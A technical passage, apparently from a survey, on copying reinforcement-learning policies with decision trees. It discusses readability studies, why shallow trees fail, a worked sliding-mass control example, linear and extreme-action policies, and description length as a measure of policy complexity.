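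The study shows that a small tree is easier to follow than even a simplified network. It doesn't show how large a tree can get before people can no longer follow it, because every participant worked with the same tree. The reported results cover ratings and times, but not how often people predicted the right action.

In the human study in *ReShap*, by Qian and colleagues, participants use a surrogate to work out actions in selected Atari states. In a second task, they watch pairs of clips, one of the network playing and one of the surrogate, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. The two tasks measure understanding and trust separately, which matters because people may trust a tree that plays well even if they cannot follow it. However, the trees printed in the paper are cut to depth 3, so a reader who traces one is not following the policy that earned the reported return.

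*ORCAID* used six language models instead of people to score its rules and an ordinary tree. Averaged over 15 questions, the rules scored 4.3 out of 5 on Mountain Car and the tree scored 2.1. On Half Cheetah, the rules scored 2.6 and the tree 3.0. These low scores suggest that neither kind of surrogate is easy to read on the hardest task, though it is unknown whether people would agree.

Kohler and colleagues point out that "readable" can mean either that a person can work out a single action or that they can understand the whole policy. Working out an action takes at most as many tests as the tree is deep, so the drone tree of depth 20 needs at most 20 comparisons. Understanding the whole policy means reading every leaf, and the drone tree has about 4,200. At ten seconds per leaf, the 2018 Half Cheetah tree would take more than 13 hours to read.

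People can follow a single decision in trees as deep as almost all of these tasks need, but they can understand a whole policy only on the simpler tasks. Under Vos and Verwer's depth limit of 3, the gear-change tree is readable and better than the existing controller, but a tree that reliably matches the network is too deep. None of the Half Cheetah trees with constant leaves comes close to being readable.

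Because the gear-change table is readable, Laflamme and colleagues could spot a mistake by looking at it. One of its 30 entries selects gear 5 at high speed with the engine turning fast, where a driver would expect gear 8. An engineer could correct the entry and test the car again. The same mistake would be very hard to spot in the table for a tree of depth 9, which could have hundreds of thousands of entries.

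People can still read part of a larger tree. The drone researchers suggest tracing the paths that lead to collision-prone leaves, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. An auditor can check these by hand, but must rely on PRISM for the other 1,800 or so nodes.

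## What the failure of a shallow tree says about the policy

A shallow tree can fail to copy a policy well for at least five reasons, and each has its own check. The failure alone therefore doesn't show that the policy is complex.

| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The tests do not line up with the boundaries between the policy's actions | Try oblique tests or add new variables |
| The training data lack states that the tree will enter | Collect data from more states, including those the tree reaches |
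| The training algorithm picks tests greedily and misses good trees | Search all trees of the given depth |
| The teacher is more complicated than its return requires | Look for a simpler policy with the same return |
| The task itself requires many distinctions | Prove that no shallow tree earns the return |

Of the reasons a shallow tree might fail, only a demanding task makes a deep tree unavoidable. This reason is also the hardest to establish, because it requires a proof that covers every shallow tree. Failing to find a shallow tree that works proves little, since a different new variable might still help where oblique tests did not.

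### Three failures examined

The table applies the checks to two tasks from the depth sweeps and to maze-7, the model where dtPAYNT found no near-optimal tree up to depth 8.

| Possible reason | LunarLander | CartPole-SwingUp | Maze-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable tests | Likely for axis-parallel trees | Likely | Open |
| Missing training states | Confirmed for oblique trees | Likely | Ruled out |
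| Greedy training | Open for axis-parallel trees | Open | Ruled out, but the search did not finish |
| Complicated teacher | Did not stop oblique trees | Open | Ruled out |
| Demanding task | Ruled out for oblique trees | Open | Open |

On LunarLander, oblique trees succeeded at depth 2 once states from the bounding box replaced the teacher's episodes as training data. The teacher, the training algorithm and the number of attempts stayed the same, so the choice of training states caused the earlier failure. Engelhardt and colleagues report that the depth-2 trees achieved a higher return than the teacher. A simple policy can therefore at least match the teacher's return, and any extra complexity in the teacher did not stop a shallow tree from learning from it.

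Axis-parallel trees failed even with iterative sampling, probably because their tests are unsuitable. But greedy training may also have contributed, since nobody has searched all axis-parallel trees of depth 10, and Ringer and Tokic's larger tree shows that such tests can work. Engelhardt and colleagues also warn that a tree with a result of "10+" may have missed the threshold by a tiny margin.

On CartPole-SwingUp, only trees that combined oblique tests with iterative sampling succeeded, so both changes seem to matter. The evidence is weaker than for LunarLander because the iterative method also had more attempts and the bounding box failed on this task. The teacher may also have contributed to the failures, although Vos and Verwer's axis-parallel trees for a similar task needed many leaves even without a teacher.

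For maze-7, dtPAYNT optimised the return on the full model without a teacher or training data, so neither can explain the result. But dtPAYNT ran out of time, and Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed only tests that compare one of the maze's nine variables with a constant. A better tree of depth 8 may exist with the same tests, and other kinds of test may allow a much shallower tree.

### A mass that must stop at the origin

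Even a completed search rules out only trees that use the permitted tests. A standard problem from control theory shows how much the choice of tests can matter. A unit mass slides without friction along a line, with position x and velocity v. The controller can apply any force between −1 and 1 and must bring the mass to rest at x = 0 as fast as possible.

If the controller brakes at full force, the mass travels a further v²/2 before it stops. It therefore comes to rest at

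s = x + v|v|/2.

If this point, s = x + v|v|/2, is to the right of the origin, the controller should push left at full force, and if it is to the left, push right at full force. The best force is thus −sign(s), except when s is exactly zero, where the controller should brake.

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains why full force is best in problems like this. If the objective does not penalise force, the best force at each moment maximises the product of the force and a coefficient that does not depend on the force. This product is largest at one end of the permitted range, unless the coefficient is zero. For the sliding mass, the coefficient changes linearly over time, so it changes sign at most once. The controller therefore accelerates, switches once and brakes.

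Now let x and v range from −1 to 1, and let a tree's error be the share of this square where it pushes the wrong way. An axis-parallel tree of depth d can cut v into 2^(d−1) equal strips and then test x once in each. In a strip of width w centred on velocity m, the best placement of that test leaves an area of about |m|w²/4 on the wrong side. Adding up the strips gives, from depth 2 onwards,

error = 2^−(d+2).

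An oblique tree can use a sloping line in each strip, which follows the curve more closely and reduces the error to 4^−(d+1).

| Depth | Axis-parallel tests on x and v | Oblique tests on x and v | Axis-parallel tests with s as a variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.098% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.39% | 0.0061% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.098% | 0.00038% | 0% |

Unequal strips would improve the first two columns a little, but as with the diagonal boundary, a tree with axis-parallel tests must keep growing deeper to become more accurate. The whole braking phase also runs along the boundary that the tree reproduces badly, because s stays at zero while the mass brakes.

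The policy is the same in every column, so depth measures its complexity only relative to the tests the tree can use. One could cheat by adding the teacher's own action as a variable, which would give every two-action policy depth 1. The variable s is a fairer addition because it has a physical meaning and a one-line definition.

*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) makes a similar comparison for controllers that choose each action by planning ahead. A list of such a controller's linear pieces grows with their number, but the paper's bound on the size of a sufficient neural network does not depend explicitly on that number and is lower when the control law changes less steeply. The comparison is not quite even, because the list is exact and the network only has to approximate the controller.

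### What the tests do in trees that work

Engelhardt and colleagues found tests in their oblique trees that work much like the boundary s = 0. They ran each tree and plotted the distance from the current state to each node's dividing plane. At some nodes, which they call equilibrium nodes, the distance falls to nearly zero and stays there because the tree steers the system onto the plane and holds it on the plane. The distance does not settle near zero at the swing-up nodes, which switch the action at the right moments to put energy into the system.

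In the depth-2 tree for LunarLander, all three nodes are equilibrium nodes. After about 40 steps the spacecraft is close to all three planes and stays there, sinking at a steady speed, until it touches down at about step 280. The tree mainly has to maintain this steady motion, which helps explain why such a small tree is enough. Of the tree's eight variables, the return is most sensitive to the weights on vertical speed, tilt and horizontal speed. Setting the weights on the two leg sensors to zero changes little.

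A depth-3 tree for Pendulum has an equilibrium node at the root and two swing-up nodes below it. Near the upright position, the root's plane is approximately ω = −5.3 sin θ, where θ is the arm's angle from upright and ω its turning speed. Engelhardt and colleagues compare this with the speed at which the arm would just reach the top without any torque. At that speed, its kinetic energy equals the potential energy it still has to gain:

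(1/6) m ℓ² ω² = ½ m g ℓ (1 − cos θ).

With g = 10 and ℓ = 1, this gives ω ≈ −7.7 sin(θ/2). The paper has 5.5 instead of 7.7, apparently because of a lost factor of 2. For small angles, the corrected formula becomes ω ≈ −3.9θ. The tree has ω ≈ −5.3θ, so it brings the arm in somewhat faster than a free swing would. The published formula gives −2.7θ, which is further from the tree than the corrected value.

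The trees for Acrobot and Mountain Car have only swing-up nodes, because these tasks end once the system reaches its goal. Pendulum and CartPole-SwingUp, which needed the deepest oblique trees, require the controller to swing a pole up and then balance it. Seyde and colleagues saw the same two phases in a neural network for a similar swing-up task. The network used extreme forces for the swing and forces near zero for balancing. The need to do both may therefore account for some of the depth, but the node plots cannot show that a shallower tree would fail, because they describe only trees that worked.

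### Teachers with unnecessary detail

Mountain Car has only two state variables, so one can draw a whole policy as a map. Engelhardt and colleagues mapped their teacher's policy and found patches of "no acceleration" in one corner and an area of "accelerate right" in another, both in states that the teacher's episodes never visit. An exact copy would have to reproduce these regions too. The trees of depth 1 and 2 have much simpler maps and still solve the task.

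They suggest that trees sometimes outperform their teachers because a small tree cannot copy such flaws. The evidence from Mountain Car is mixed. In the version with continuous force, the depth-1 tree earned 94.2 points and the teacher 93.5. The scores of deeper trees gradually fell towards the teacher's, which fits this explanation. In the ordinary version, the teacher was slightly faster than the simple trees shown beside it.

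Another sign of unnecessary detail is that a network handles mirror-image situations differently even though the task is symmetric. *ORCAID* tests for this by extracting rules from a network, mirroring some of them, and letting the mirrored rules override the network. This increased the return in 61% of attempts on Swimmer, by up to 4.2%, and in 14% on Half Cheetah, by up to 2.9%. A faithful tree would need extra tests to reproduce these asymmetries, although removing them would improve the policy. The largest gains probably overstate the benefit a little, because they are the best of many random attempts.

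Counting a network's linear regions might seem a more direct measure of its complexity. Aytekin's exact conversion of a ReLU network into a decision tree gives a leaf to each possible pattern of positive neurons, and the states that share a pattern form a linear region. The number of times the system moves from one region to another during an episode is therefore the number of times the converted tree would change leaves.

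In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted these crossings for four simulated robots. They trained 18 network designs with 32 to 192 neurons, all of which learned to perform well. On Half Cheetah, training added little fine detail along the paths that the robot usually takes. The density of regions along the final policy's path rose by only about 50% during training, and it was similar along paths produced by random actions. LunarLander, which does not involve a repeating gait, gave similar results.

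The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, so a network with 192 neurons crosses about six times as many regions as one with 32, although both can do the task. Much of the count therefore depends on the network size the designer chose, and it is a poor measure of how complicated the behaviour has to be.

Cohan and colleagues also trained networks to imitate their Half Cheetah teachers, and the imitators crossed far fewer linear regions. This suggests that part of a teacher's structure is left over from its training. However, the imitators moved through the state space less, so they may not have reproduced the teacher's behaviour, and the results come mostly from repetitive movements. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), a later theoretical paper, studies how regions are distributed near the training data and acknowledges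 that a useful measure of a network's complexity is hard to establish.

### Linear policies for walking robots

The most convincing evidence that a teacher is needlessly complicated is a simple policy that earns as much reward. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues looked for such policies for six simulated robots in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017). Their simplest policy sets each torque to a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. A second policy takes the sines of random weighted sums of the state variables and combines them linearly. They compared both with published results for neural networks.

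| Robot | Linear policy | Random sine features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy came within 14% of the network on every robot. On Half Cheetah it earned about as much as the network that Bastani and colleagues copied with a tree of thousands of constant leaves, so a depth-0 tree with a linear leaf can reach a similar return. Ringer and Tokic's later teacher earned about twice as much, so this result does not extend to every level of performance.

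Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, showed that a simple random search through the weights can find linear policies. The search needed no more experience than the best methods of the time and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competitor, but its results varied widely between runs.

These policies also benefit from easy tests, in which the robot starts upright and the episode ends if it falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push could make their walker fall, after which it could not get up. When they made the task harder by sometimes starting the walker on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but two more complicated policies, a neural network and a policy with 500 sine features, had more efficient gaits. The policy with sine features did best.

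*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that these benchmarks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. This concern remains in later work. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) criticises earlier linear policies for unrealistic, high-frequency leg movements. It also describes linear controllers that can perform a backflip or a cartwheel by changing their weights over time. Such a controller is simple at each moment, but a tree copying it would need time as a variable and tests to select the right weights.

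*RANDPOL* (2025) tests a related simplification on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. It fixes the network's hidden layers at random values and trains only the last layer. The robot walks about as well as with a fully trained network. Although this policy has few trained weights, a tree might need as many leaves to copy it as to copy the fully trained network, because the fixed neurons still shape its output.

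### Policies that use only extreme actions

A tree with constant leaves copies smoothly varying torques badly, but this matters less if the best torques are always at their limits. Seyde and colleagues tested this by allowing controllers only the largest or smallest action at each joint. When trained with four different learning algorithms, these controllers generally did about as well as ordinary ones on simulated control tasks. The ordinary controllers often drifted towards extreme actions too.

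A controller limited to extreme actions might do well merely because those actions help it explore. To test the quality of the final policy separately from exploration, Seyde and colleagues trained new controllers to imitate finished, unrestricted teachers. The student acted while the teacher supplied the correct actions, as in DAgger. Students limited to extreme actions did well on every task tested except Humanoid, so the smooth variation in the teachers' actions usually had little effect on the return.

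The argument for full force assumes that the reward does not penalise force. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the force, the best force is usually −1, 0 or 1. If it grows with the square of the force, intermediate values are generally best. In the cart-pole swing-up task, which penalises force, the restricted controller balanced the pole but kept incurring penalties for large pushes. Real robots also have to limit energy use and wear.

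When a policy needs only extreme actions, a constant leaf can output them exactly. Half Cheetah has six joints, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations of extreme torques, and a tree with six levels has enough leaves for all of them. The tree may still need many more levels to represent the boundaries between the combinations, as it does for the sliding mass.

### Depth and description length

Depth also doesn't distinguish a policy with a simple rule from one with no rule at all. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions according to the parity of a 20-bit state. An exact axis-parallel tree needs depth 20, but the rule fits in one sentence. If the action for each state were instead chosen by a coin toss, an exact tree would almost certainly also need depth 20, but the policy would usually have no description much shorter than the full list of about a million actions.

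Description length captures this difference by counting the bits needed to specify the policy. In work from 2021, Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it to choose trees that copy a teacher's estimates of how much better or worse each action is than average. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both know the states, while only the sender knows the teacher's estimates. The sender transmits a tree and then the corrections to its predictions. A larger tree costs more bits but needs smaller corrections, so the best tree minimises

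cost of the corrections + λ · cost of the tree,

where λ sets the importance of simplicity. For a tree with L tests, their formula for the second cost comes to about 2L + 1 bits. The first cost is the logarithm of the average variance within the leaves.

Liu and colleagues compared trees on three video games. Some trees took the raw images as input, and others took variables that a neural network had extracted, such as the distance between a bird and a pillar. They built the trees either with CART, which chooses each test greedily, or with a search that looks ahead to the quality of the whole tree before choosing a test.

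| Game | Leaves: raw images, greedy | Leaves: object variables, greedy | Leaves: object variables, look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 1,007 | 204 | 62 |
| Space Invaders | 705 | 375 | 76 |
| Assault | 642 | 315 | 83 |

The smallest trees fitted the teacher at least as well as the largest. The comparison also separates the effects of unsuitable variables and greedy training. In Flappy Bird, better variables reduced the number of leaves fivefold, and the look-ahead search reduced it another threefold. In the other two games, the search made the larger difference. Part of the reduction may come from the search's direct penalty on size, but the search also fitted the teacher better than the greedy methods did with the same number of leaves. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the trees could play the games.

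Measuring depth instead of leaf count would hide most of this improvement. A tree with 1,007 leaves has at least ten levels and one with 62 has at least six, so a sixteenfold reduction in leaves lowers the minimum depth by only four levels.

The formula for the tree's complexity depends only on the number of tests, so an oblique test with 50 weights counts the same as a comparison with one threshold. It also leaves out the network that turns images into objects. A full description length would include the weights and the network. The trick of making the teacher's action a variable would then fail, because the description would have to contain the teacher. The sliding mass would still have a short description, consisting of one test and the formula for s.
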